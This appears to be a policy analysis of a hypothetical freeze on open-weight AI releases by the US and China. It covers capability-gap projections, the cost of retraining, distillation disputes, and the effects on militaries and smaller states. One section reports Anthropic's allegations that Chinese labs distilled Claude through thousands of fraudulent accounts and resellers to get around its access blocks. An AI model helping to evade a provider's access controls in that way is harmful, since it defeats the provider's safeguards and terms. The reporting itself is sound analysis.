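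China could now impose a national freeze on releases above a threshold. The ministries have drafted the thresholds, companies are already registering, and officials would only need to replace automatic licences with case-by-case decisions. The main obstacle is that Beijing benefits from open releases. In the United States, letters to the handful of companies that publish large models could start a freeze within days, though it might not last and would stop only American releases. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in developing them.

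A joint freeze would avoid that problem. Each government could see within hours if the other side's laboratories published a model in breach of the agreement, though private transfers to allies would be much harder to detect. The two governments had already made progress on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents when China published its draft in October, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. MacCarthy thinks they could cooperate on narrow technical risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. A shared test that blocks the most dangerous models therefore seems more realistic in peacetime than a halt to all strong releases.

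In a war, the two governments could act separately, and China's freeze would face fewer legal obstacles. Washington might also try to stop developers in other countries by restricting their access to chips. In the 2025 rule, BIS claimed authority over closed weights trained anywhere on American hardware. If it revived that claim and dropped the exemption for published models, Mistral in Paris might have to choose between publishing its next large model and buying more chips from Nvidia.

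## How fast would the already-published weights fall behind?

If every developer stopped publishing and nobody improved the models already in circulation, the best of them would go from about four months behind the closed frontier to sixteen within a year. Ordinary users could probably recover a few of those months by improving the models, and a well-funded laboratory could probably recover a good deal more. The public would lose less from a freeze in China alone, because American developers would keep publishing. The best open models would then be perhaps six to nine months behind.

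### A simple projection

The capability gap t years into a freeze is

gap(t) = G + c·t − u(t)

G is the gap on the day the freeze begins, c is the number of points closed models gain in a year, and u(t) is the number of points people have added to the old weights by then. On the ECI, Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 gives G = 8, and the recent pace of the frontier gives c = 14. If users add nothing, the projection runs as follows:

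| Time since the freeze began | Gap in ECI points | Lag, with Epoch's allowance for noise | Lag, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 15 | 10 months | 12 months |
| 1 year | 22 | 16 months | 18 months |
| 2 years | 36 | 28 months | 30 months |

Without new releases or user gains, the lag grows by one month every month, whatever the value of c.

After a year of freeze, the 22-point gap between the best downloadable model and the best closed service would be roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model in the spring of 2024, scores 128.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a difference of 21.2. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can handle. If that still holds, a gap of 8 points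 means that closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as open ones can, and a gap of 22 points means about 21 times as long.

Closed models would keep improving in frequent steps. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after Fable 5.1, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 has led the ECI for much longer than three months.

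The old weights wouldn't get worse during a freeze. In August, Cloutier and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks (long jobs that a model carries out with tools) on which Anthropic had built more than $65 billion of annual revenue. Both models would still be able to do those tasks after a year-long freeze. Their knowledge would become outdated, but a search tool can supply recent facts.

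The starting gap matters less than how long the freeze lasts. Kimi K3 is 5 points below Claude Fable 5 in the September table, and starting from 5 points instead of 8 would delay each projected gap by less than three months. The true gap could also be wider than 8 points, since open models do worse on private benchmarks.

### What users could add to old weights

The assumption that users add nothing is certainly wrong. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training. It sorted them into five types: giving the model tools, writing better prompts, building scaffolding (software that breaks a job into steps and feeds them to the model), choosing the best of several answers, and generating data for further training. To compare techniques that help with different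 tasks, it estimated how much training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than five times as much computation, and some to more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

A fivefold gain sounds like enough to make up for most of a year's freeze. If the frontier's 14 points a year come from a tenfold annual rise in training computation, counting better methods as extra computation, a fivefold gain would be worth about 10 points.

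This is probably much too high for the models of late 2026. Davidson and colleagues only reviewed other people's results, and people tend to publish a technique with the benchmark it helps most. Developers have also built many of these techniques into their models since 2023. In July 2025 Alibaba published two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly and one that first reasons at length. The first scores 139.0 on the ECI and the second 144.8. A user who had only the direct version could have gained nearly 6 points by teaching it to reason, but most leading open models already reason at release, so that gain is no longer available.

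As a rough check, the table uses Epoch AI's newer scores, from September, to compare earlier and later versions of the same or closely related open models. Outsiders made the last two upgrades listed, and the original developers made the rest.

| Earlier model | Later model | Weeks between | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | +6.6 |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 17 | +5.5 |
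| GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 | 8 | +4.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | 10 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 16 | +5.9 |
| Llama 2-70B | Stable Beluga 2 | under 1 | +3.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | Vicuna-13B | 7 | −6.0 |

The developers' upgrades show what is possible with a laboratory's staff and computers. The two outside efforts are closer to what a small group can do, though they date from 2023 and their scores are very uncertain. Stability AI's fine-tuned Llama gained about 3 points. Vicuna, which academics trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, lost 6. Vicuna may well have been more pleasant to talk to, since its makers wanted a good chatbot and the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning.

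The choice of index matters as well. GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5.1 and gained only 1.2 points on the ECI, but it gained 11 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the leading open weights model on the Intelligence Index v4.1*. Although the two scales have different units, 11 points was more than GLM-5.2's remaining distance from the best closed model on that index. Z.ai's further training evidently helped a great deal with the tasks Artificial Analysis tests and only slightly with the wider mix in the ECI. Users who care about one kind of work could therefore keep up better than the general projection suggests.

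A well-funded group could go further. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train K2, roughly doubling the total training computation from 3.0 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 operations, by Epoch AI's estimates. The score rose by 7.6 points in six and a half months, the same pace as the closed frontier. A laboratory that kept investing like this in old weights might hardly fall behind, but under a strict freeze the public would get nothing from it.

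Users can also use more computation on each task. Mediasat reports that Anthropic used 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, and that the work took 30 hours. Anyone with enough hardware could organise a thousand copies of an open model in a similar way, but the copies would still fail at any step that needs a skill the model lacks.

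Most of these improvements help closed models too. If a better coding tool adds 3 points to both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, the gap doesn't change. In the projection, u should count only how much more old open weights gain than closed models do from the same idea. Fine-tuning on private data often qualifies, because closed developers restrict fine-tuning. Distillation from newer closed models often qualifies too, with the added advantage that the teachers keep improving.

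The public could add perhaps five points in the first year, though the evidence would support anything from zero to eight. With five points added, the gap after a year would be 17 points instead of 22, and the lag would be about twelve months instead of sixteen. The second year would probably bring less, because people try the easiest improvements first.

### If closed progress slows down or speeds up

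According to Epoch AI, the closed frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024, rather than 14, and models that answer without reasoning at length gained only 6.

A war could push the pace back towards those figures or below them. The most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and a war between the United States and China could easily close the factories there. Governments might also take over data centres for military work, or lose some of them. Closed laboratories would still have their existing chips and could still find better training methods, so progress would be more likely to slow than stop.

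Some evidence points the other way. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that METR estimated, with many uncertainties, that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the speed of the company's AI progress. Simply doubling the 14 points would be a mistake, because Anthropic was already using its models for research while the frontier was rising at that pace, so the trend may already include part of the speed-up. The last row of this table is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

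| Closed progress per year | Circumstances | Gap after one year, no user gains | Gap after one year, 5 points of user gains | Gap after two years, no user gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | all training halts | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 points | pace before April 2024 | 16 | 11 | 24 |
| 14 points | pace since September 2024 | 22 | 17 | 36 |
| 28 points | AI doubles the current pace | 36 | 31 | 64 |

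During a slowdown, the gap in points is a better measure than the lag in months. In the top row, the lag would still grow by twelve months in a year, even though the gap in points wouldn't grow and users would narrow it.

The size of the gap also depends on why the freeze happened. If governments ordered it in peacetime, with chips and investment still flowing, the gap would probably be about 22 points after a year, minus whatever improvements users add. A war would make a broad freeze more likely and would also tend to slow progress on closed models, so 10 to 15 points seems a better guess in that case.

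### If only one country stops

A Chinese freeze on new releases would remove the strongest publishers of open models, but not all of them. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists four leaders among open models with more than 150 billion parameters, all of them Chinese: Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis' separate ranking of open models of every size places Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, just behind the Chinese leaders.

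Thinking Machines released the first Inkling-Small on 15 July 2026 and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a day later, which allows a clean comparison. These are their scores in Epoch AI's September table, along with those of three other models from outside China. Lag is measured up to each model's release or launch, using the strict count.

| Model | Country | ECI | First closed model to score as high | Lag |
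|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |
| Inkling-Small | United States | 150.2 | GPT-5 Pro | 9.2 months |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | 143.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 142.5 | o1 | 16 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 142.4 | o1 | 15.5 months |

If China had stopped all releases just after Kimi K3's weights came out, the public could have kept using K3 instead of dropping to Inkling-Small's level. K3's lag would have grown by a month each month, reaching nine months in about December. By then American developers, if they kept pace with the frontier, would have been close to publishing something as good as K3. The lag would then have settled around nine months and the gap at about 12 points. Under a worldwide freeze, both the lag and the gap would have kept growing.

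This estimate depends heavily on one company, Thinking Machines. In June, before Inkling-Small came out, the best American open model in the table was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the same reasoning would have put the lag at fourteen months. American open models have done better since. On Raschka's tracker, which uses a different index, Amazon's Ergo was a little under six months behind at its release. Thinking Machines was still publishing in late November, when it released the small Inkling 2 Mini, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Six to nine months is therefore a fair range for the lag if China alone froze releases at the end of 2026. The lag could grow over time, since American developers who now build on Chinese weights would have no new ones to use.

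An American freeze would barely affect the lag, but it would matter to organisations that can't use Chinese models for legal or security reasons. Their strongest options would be the American weights already in circulation and new models from companies such as Mistral.

If both countries stopped, Mistral would be the main publisher left, and its releases might make little difference for the first year. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored almost 15 points below Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, Mistral would need about thirteen months to close a gap that size. Mistral Large 4, which has no score in the September table, may have shortened that wait. Even so, a joint freeze would have much the same effect as a worldwide one for at least several months, after which Mistral's releases would limit how far open weights fell behind.

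### Training the same capability again

A freeze withholds a particular model, but it can't stop other groups from learning to train a similar one. As training methods improve, reaching a given level of capability takes less computation each year, so more organisations can afford it.

Suppose the first model that a freeze withholds takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train, about as many as the largest Chinese runs by October 2026. Developers rarely publish what training costs. Willison quotes a CNBC report in which an unnamed source said Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train, though CNBC could not verify the figure. Epoch estimates that the model took 4.2 × 10^24 operations. At the same price per operation, the withheld model would cost about $22 million, which probably leaves out salaries, failed experiments and data preparation.

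How fast would that bill shrink? Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of five to fourteen months. That interval makes a great difference after two or three years:

| Computation needed halves every | Cost at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
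|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | $22 million | $12 million | $7 million | $4 million |
| 8 months | $22 million | $8 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| 5 months | $22 million | $4 million | $0.8 million | $0.15 million |

A university consortium or start-up with $5 million for the training run could afford it after 30 months at the slowest of these rates, 17 months at the middle rate and 11 months at the fastest. If the true starting cost were five times higher, the middle estimate would increase by about 18 months.

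Recent models widen the range still further. Epoch AI's data include estimates of training computation for some of them, which allow direct comparisons:

- DeepSeek-V3 beat the first GPT-4 by 7 points with a sixth of the computation, 21 months later. That implies that the computation needed fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year, which matches the middle row.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro came within a point of GPT-5 with about a seventh of the computation, eight and a half months later. That works out at a factor of 15 a year.
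- Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the computation, less than seven months later. At that rate the requirement would fall more than 3,000-fold in a year.

The Grok comparison can't give a real rate of progress. Epoch labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and xAI may have used far more computation than it needed. Moonshot also came later and could learn from what others had published. Comparisons like these mix general progress with differences in skill between companies, so a new group shouldn't expect to match the best companies. Still, these comparisons make the slowest row in the cost table look pessimistic.

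Groups that start from old weights could save more. Moonshot needed about 2.8 × 10^24 extra operations to turn K2 into K2.5, which would cost about $3 million at the K2 Thinking price. Epoch AI reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022, so a new group needs a huge stock of good text as well as money and chips. It also needs to know the methods. If a freeze covered technical reports as well as weights, outsiders would have to rediscover more of those methods, and estimates based on past progress would be too optimistic for them. A war that raised chip prices would also slow them.

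With publication still forbidden, the capability would spread first to organisations with a few million dollars, and reach everyone else only through a developer in a country outside the freeze, a leak or a breach of the rules. By the time a $5 million group caught up at the middle rate, closed models would have gained another 20 points. The group's model would compete poorly with them, but it could still do whatever had worried the governments that ordered the freeze. If they were worried about a specific skill, such as writing exploits for a web browser, the freeze would have given defenders about one to two and a half more years, or somewhat longer if training costs more than estimated from the Kimi figure.

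## What would rival laboratories and states lose?

A rival that trains its own strong models would lose little from a release freeze. China's leading laboratories would keep their unpublished models, their chips and most of their ways of learning from competitors. Companies and countries that build on other people's weights, mostly Chinese ones, would lose much more.

### How a laboratory catches up

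Most followers have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch considers three ways a company might make up for having a tenth of a leader's computing power: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

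Poorer companies also invent new methods. DeepSeek devised MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a way to train a model by trial and error that needs less computing power. But testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power, and richer companies can pay researchers more. Epoch AI therefore doubts that followers invent faster than leaders. A release freeze wouldn't affect this work, since it happens inside the laboratory.

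Rivals can copy a leader that publishes very little. OpenAI released neither the weights of o1, its first reasoning model, nor the details of its training, yet several companies built reasoning models within months. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of Epoch's admittedly speculative estimate for o1. Followers evidently gain a lot from knowing that something can be done, and a freeze on open-weight releases can't prevent that while closed companies keep launching products.

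Copying still takes time. Epoch estimates that even a company that learned the full recipe on launch day would need perhaps three months for a new training run. The frontier gains about 3.5 ECI points in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move in both directions between American and Chinese laboratories. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, which makes it hard for DeepSeek to hire them away. A freeze on releases wouldn't stop researchers from changing employers, though a war between the two countries probably would.

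A freeze would mainly stop laboratories from building on other companies' new weights. A laboratory can download a model and train it further instead of training one from scratch. It can also read details of the model's design, such as the number of layers, from the files. China's leading laboratories train their own base models, so they depend less on other companies' weights than smaller developers do.

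Rivals could still steal models under a freeze, and they would have more reason to. Nobody needs to steal Kimi K3, because anyone can download it. If a freeze kept Moonshot from publishing K3's successor, the only complete copies would be on servers belonging to Moonshot and its partners, and a rival government might think they were worth stealing.

| Route | Effect of a freeze on new weights |
|---|---|
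| own research and training | none |
| published papers and code | none, unless the order covers them too |
| other companies' weights and designs | closed for new models, open for old ones |
| distillation from closed models | none while the API stays open |
| distillation from new open models | closed, except through an API |
| hired staff | none |
| theft | still possible, with more to steal |
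| chips | none |

### Distillation and the dispute over it

To distil a model, a laboratory sends it many tasks and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Epoch AI considers this the most promising way for followers to catch up. It guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

How much carries over depends on the skill and on the size of the student model. DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen models on the outputs of R1. R1 itself scored 97.3 per cent on MATH, a mathematics test, and 71.5 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The student with seven billion parameters scored 92.8 and 49.1. The one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9 on MATH but only 33.8 on GPQA, where guessing among the four answers gives 25. Small students seem to learn methods for working through problems more easily than knowledge. Large companies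 are less constrained by model size, but they still need their own trial-and-error training to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so anyone there who wants to distil it has to get round the block. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had produced more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

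The companies collected very different amounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of text, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If every exchange was equally long, Moonshot got about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek little more than one billion. DeepSeek's share could still have been useful, since some of its requests had Claude grade answers, but so little text can't explain much of what DeepSeek's models can do.

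Anthropic later made larger accusations. In a letter to two senators, it said Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, Tom's Hardware reported. By September it had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

Outsiders can't check most of this because the evidence is in Anthropic's account records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses distillation as an argument for chip controls, which it has long supported. None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story. Moonshot has since said that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture.

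But OpenAI has made accusations similar to Anthropic's, and Reuters journalists who reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements concluded that Chinese models do train on the answers of American ones, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. Distillation probably explains some of the Chinese laboratories' progress, but far from all of it. The investment firm Sequoia Capital takes this view too in *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. It credits Chinese laboratories with excellent researchers and strong base models of their own, and thinks distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong base model and one near the frontier.

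A release freeze would not stop distillation through an API. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale either. Companies therefore had to detect and block the accounts used for it themselves.

An open model is in some ways better than a closed one for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Its owner can't ban anyone from using it, and the new model can learn from the probability the open model gives to every possible next word instead of only from the word it picks. According to a person quoted by Reuters, Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models now that Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. If the Meta model is Muse Spark Open, Meta can't stop this, but an American freeze would keep Moonshot from downloading the next version. Access to new open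 models for distillation is probably the most useful thing a Chinese laboratory would lose in an American freeze.

### What has slowed the Chinese laboratories

Chip controls and blocked accounts have delayed Chinese laboratories in a way that a release freeze would not. Reuters reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times) that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 launch of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. New American limits on overseas computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

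Those limits are part of the chip rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies can't legally import Nvidia's best chips, but they had been renting them in data centres abroad. Operators outside the United States now need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Operators who already had such customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

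Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that pattern, K4 would arrive in about January 2027, but a person who knows the company's operations told Reuters that it could slip to mid-2027. The closed frontier would gain about 7 ECI points during a six-month delay.

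Blocked distillation and chip shortages affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation hurts sooner, because companies use distillation in the later training that produces updates between flagships. A chip shortage does more damage to pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship its basic abilities. Z.ai's recent launches fit this pattern. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, while GLM-5.5 remained unfinished.

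The Reuters account relies on anonymous sources, and Z.ai and Moonshot didn't respond to questions, so it is uncertain how much each cause contributed to the delay. The companies may get around the rule. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Smuggling is another option. American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

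Chinese chips are less reliable for training models than for running them. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

A delay in finishing Kimi K4 and a freeze on releasing its weights look much the same to someone waiting to download it, but only the delay leaves Moonshot without the model. Under a freeze, the company could still sell the finished model through its API, use it in its own research and distil it into smaller ones.

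### Who loses when one country stops?

Chinese laboratories would lose little from an American freeze on new open-weight releases, because their own open models are stronger than the American ones. Their engineers might still learn from new American designs, or train their own models on the American models' outputs to improve particular skills, but they would be unlikely to replace their base models with weaker ones.

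A Chinese freeze would withhold much more from Americans, because many American developers build on Chinese weights and would have no new ones to adapt. Thorbecke expects a cut-off would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than it would hurt China's own AI industry.

A Chinese freeze would affect Chinese laboratories because they learn from each other's releases. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) described this sharing as an essential part of how China was catching up. Beijing could preserve it by letting companies exchange weights within China, and already seems to be moving in that direction. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a system in which companies release basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review, and keep the most sensitive models for domestic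 use.

Chinese companies would also lose the use of foreign hosts' chips to serve their new models, and that loss would be harder to make up. They are short of chips both to train models and to serve customers. A few days after Moonshot launched Kimi K2 in 2025, it acknowledged users' feedback that the model was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explains that publishing the weights lets foreign hosts with plenty of Nvidia chips serve the model instead. Under a freeze, Moonshot could still sell API access abroad, but it would have to find the chips itself while the United States is making them harder to rent.

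Governments would lose a way to test each other's models. CAISI, the American testing centre, downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers. If China stopped releasing weights, CAISI would have to send its questions to a Chinese company's API, which would show the company what the Americans were testing for. CAISI could also never be sure that the API was running the same model the Chinese government used. Chinese testers already have both problems with Claude and GPT-6 Astra, so the American government would lose more information than the Chinese government if both countries stopped releases.

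### Armies can keep old copies

The best-known military use of open weights is ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the Chinese army had made it by fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model from the American company Meta. Meta replied that this violated its terms, but as The Diplomat pointed out, it could never enforce them against an army. The researchers' paper didn't say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, so The Diplomat's claim that the army had begun deploying it goes further than the evidence.

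Chinese models have since taken Llama's place. In October 2025 Reuters counted a dozen Chinese army procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. These notices show what units wanted to buy, so they are better evidence of military interest than of use in the field. The American government treats two of the Chinese companies as military suppliers. It put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's army, and Zhipu disputed the factual basis for the decision, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*. It has also designated Alibaba a "Chinese military company", which Alibaba is contesting, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

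A freeze would take almost nothing from the Chinese army. The makers of ChatBIT could run their 13-billion-parameter model on a laptop indefinitely. For something better, they could fine-tune a copy of DeepSeek or Kimi they already had, or ask a Chinese company for an unpublished model. The case for an American freeze on these grounds was stronger in 2024, when The Diplomat took the army's choice of Llama as a sign that China thought its own models were well behind. By late 2026, Chinese companies were publishing the strongest open models.

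The American military also has reasons to want open weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss on classified networks with no outside connection and no usage policy to negotiate. Under an American freeze, the Pentagon could keep using gpt-oss and buy newer models privately. It would again have to negotiate terms, as it did with Anthropic, but it could do so with American laboratories.

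An army with no domestic laboratory and no friendly supplier would lose the most. It could keep its old models, which might be good enough to translate documents or sort reports for years. But success in breaking into networks or defending them depends on the other side's tools, so a model two years behind could be close to useless against a well-defended opponent.

### Countries without a frontier laboratory

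Most countries can't replace imported models with their own. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier systems, and the cost of training at the frontier multiplies by two to three and a half each year. At that rate, a training run costs eight to 43 times as much after three years. The paper concludes that a smaller state can realistically control where a model runs and what data it receives, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

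Many governments therefore start from open weights that others have released. An index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty were language models, and the developers of 40 disclosed how they had built them. Of those 40, 17 were trained from scratch, 19 used existing open weights and four did both, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the people who compiled the index.

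The borrowed weights are often Chinese, even in countries on poor terms with Beijing. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received some government funding, was Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026. People who looked at its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The developers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model, used Qwen.

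Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model in June 2026, two days after the American order that made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5. Lawfare presents this as a response to the order, along with Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day before. Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order can at most have affected when it released the model. Rio's model, however, might have taken very little time to make. According to *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, a Hugging Face page by someone who converted the model for home use, the company Nex-AGI reports that Rio's model is a blend of 60 per cent Nex-N2-Pro and 40 per cent Qwen3.5-397B. The page's author hadn't verified the ratio.

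Such a blend is simple arithmetic. If a weight is 0.50 in one model and 0.40 in the other, the merged weight is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 0.46, and a program repeats this for all 397 billion weights. The result works only because Nex-AGI made Nex-N2-Pro by training Qwen3.5-397B further, so each weight has roughly the same function in both models. If Nex-AGI is right, Rio's model contains little beyond work that Alibaba and Nex-AGI had already done.

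Rio could keep this model through any freeze, since Alibaba can't revoke the licence, but it wouldn't get the next Qwen. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) calls this a "dead end" because an organisation that only adapts other people's models can keep improving the last one it has, but can't rebuild it differently without the original data and training recipe.

The loss would take a while to show. DeepSeek V3 was already 15 months old when Rakuten launched its model, so projects like this one don't use the newest weights. If a freeze began in late 2026, Rakuten could still move from DeepSeek V3 to a much stronger model that was already public, but it would then run out of upgrades.

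Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, expects restrictions to do more harm than this. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the graphics processors that AI needs, and China and the United States have nearly as many such sites as the rest of the world combined. People in countries without such sites can still download a small model and run it on ordinary servers. He argues that if governments removed that option, people would turn to foreign cloud services, unofficial copies and suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people did, and the risk might not fall.

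Gomes's evidence for this is mostly about other kinds of restriction. It includes the smuggling of chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. A freeze that left existing weights legal would also drive fewer people to use models in secret than a ban on using them, because the small models he has in mind would still be easy to find. His argument about dependence is stronger. The price of running a model at GPT-3.5's level of performance fell more than 280-fold in under two years, but a country that relies on a foreign supplier's API still sends its data abroad and can be cut off.

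Open weights also leave a country dependent on whoever publishes the next model. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) describes China's October draft as a potential shift away from its long-standing support for open models. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including by barring public release. CFG, a European think tank, warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open weights uncritically, it "simply substitutes one dependency" for another. Woodward and Rogoyski still recommend open weights as one of several hedges, although they find them more exposed to politics than people commonly assume.

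### Does openness win influence or give away an advantage?

Supporters of open releases say that a country gains power when others build on its technology. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that a country with a technological lead can either guard its technology or spread it so widely that the rest of the world depends on it. In July's open letter on American AI leadership, published by Microsoft, companies pointed to the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and parts of the US military's systems.

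Opponents answer that a rival can use whatever a country publishes. Anthropic makes this argument about distilled models, which it expects to lack the original's safeguards. It warns that publishing their weights spreads dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes a related fear in Washington, that openness lets adversaries advance "on the cheap", and argues that this fear is leading the United States to give up ground to China.

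China has clearly won users by being open, but it is less clear how much power over them it has gained. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies sold to Ethiopia, which needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover some bargaining power over a network it could no longer do without. But a downloaded model, unlike a telephone network, doesn't need spare parts or engineers from its maker. ChinaTalk describes China's list of export-controlled technologies, which includes methods for processing rare earths and making magnets, as a toolbox of "weaponizable dependencies". A foreign company that can't get the magnet technology has to develop its own or keep buying magnets from someone else, whereas one that can't get the next Qwen can keep using the last one and has months to look for another supplier.

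China's leverage therefore lies in threatening to stop future releases, and it would lose much of that leverage if it stopped them. Governments that had relied on Qwen would have good reason to switch to American or French models, or to pay for their own. The United States has already seen a similar reaction to its closed models. CNAS (2026) observed in February, before the June order, that many countries were building their own AI as a hedge against Washington.

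How much a laboratory helps its rivals by publishing a model's weights depends on who is ahead. As long as American closed models lead overall and Chinese models lead among open ones, Meta gives Chinese laboratories little by publishing Muse Spark Open, and Moonshot gives OpenAI little by publishing Kimi. The case for withholding weights would be much stronger if the best open model were also the best model overall, or if it had a dangerous skill that rivals' own models lacked. Moonshot and Tencent seem to have had the second possibility in mind when they cut their models' hacking abilities before release, which protected against that danger and let them keep their foreign users.

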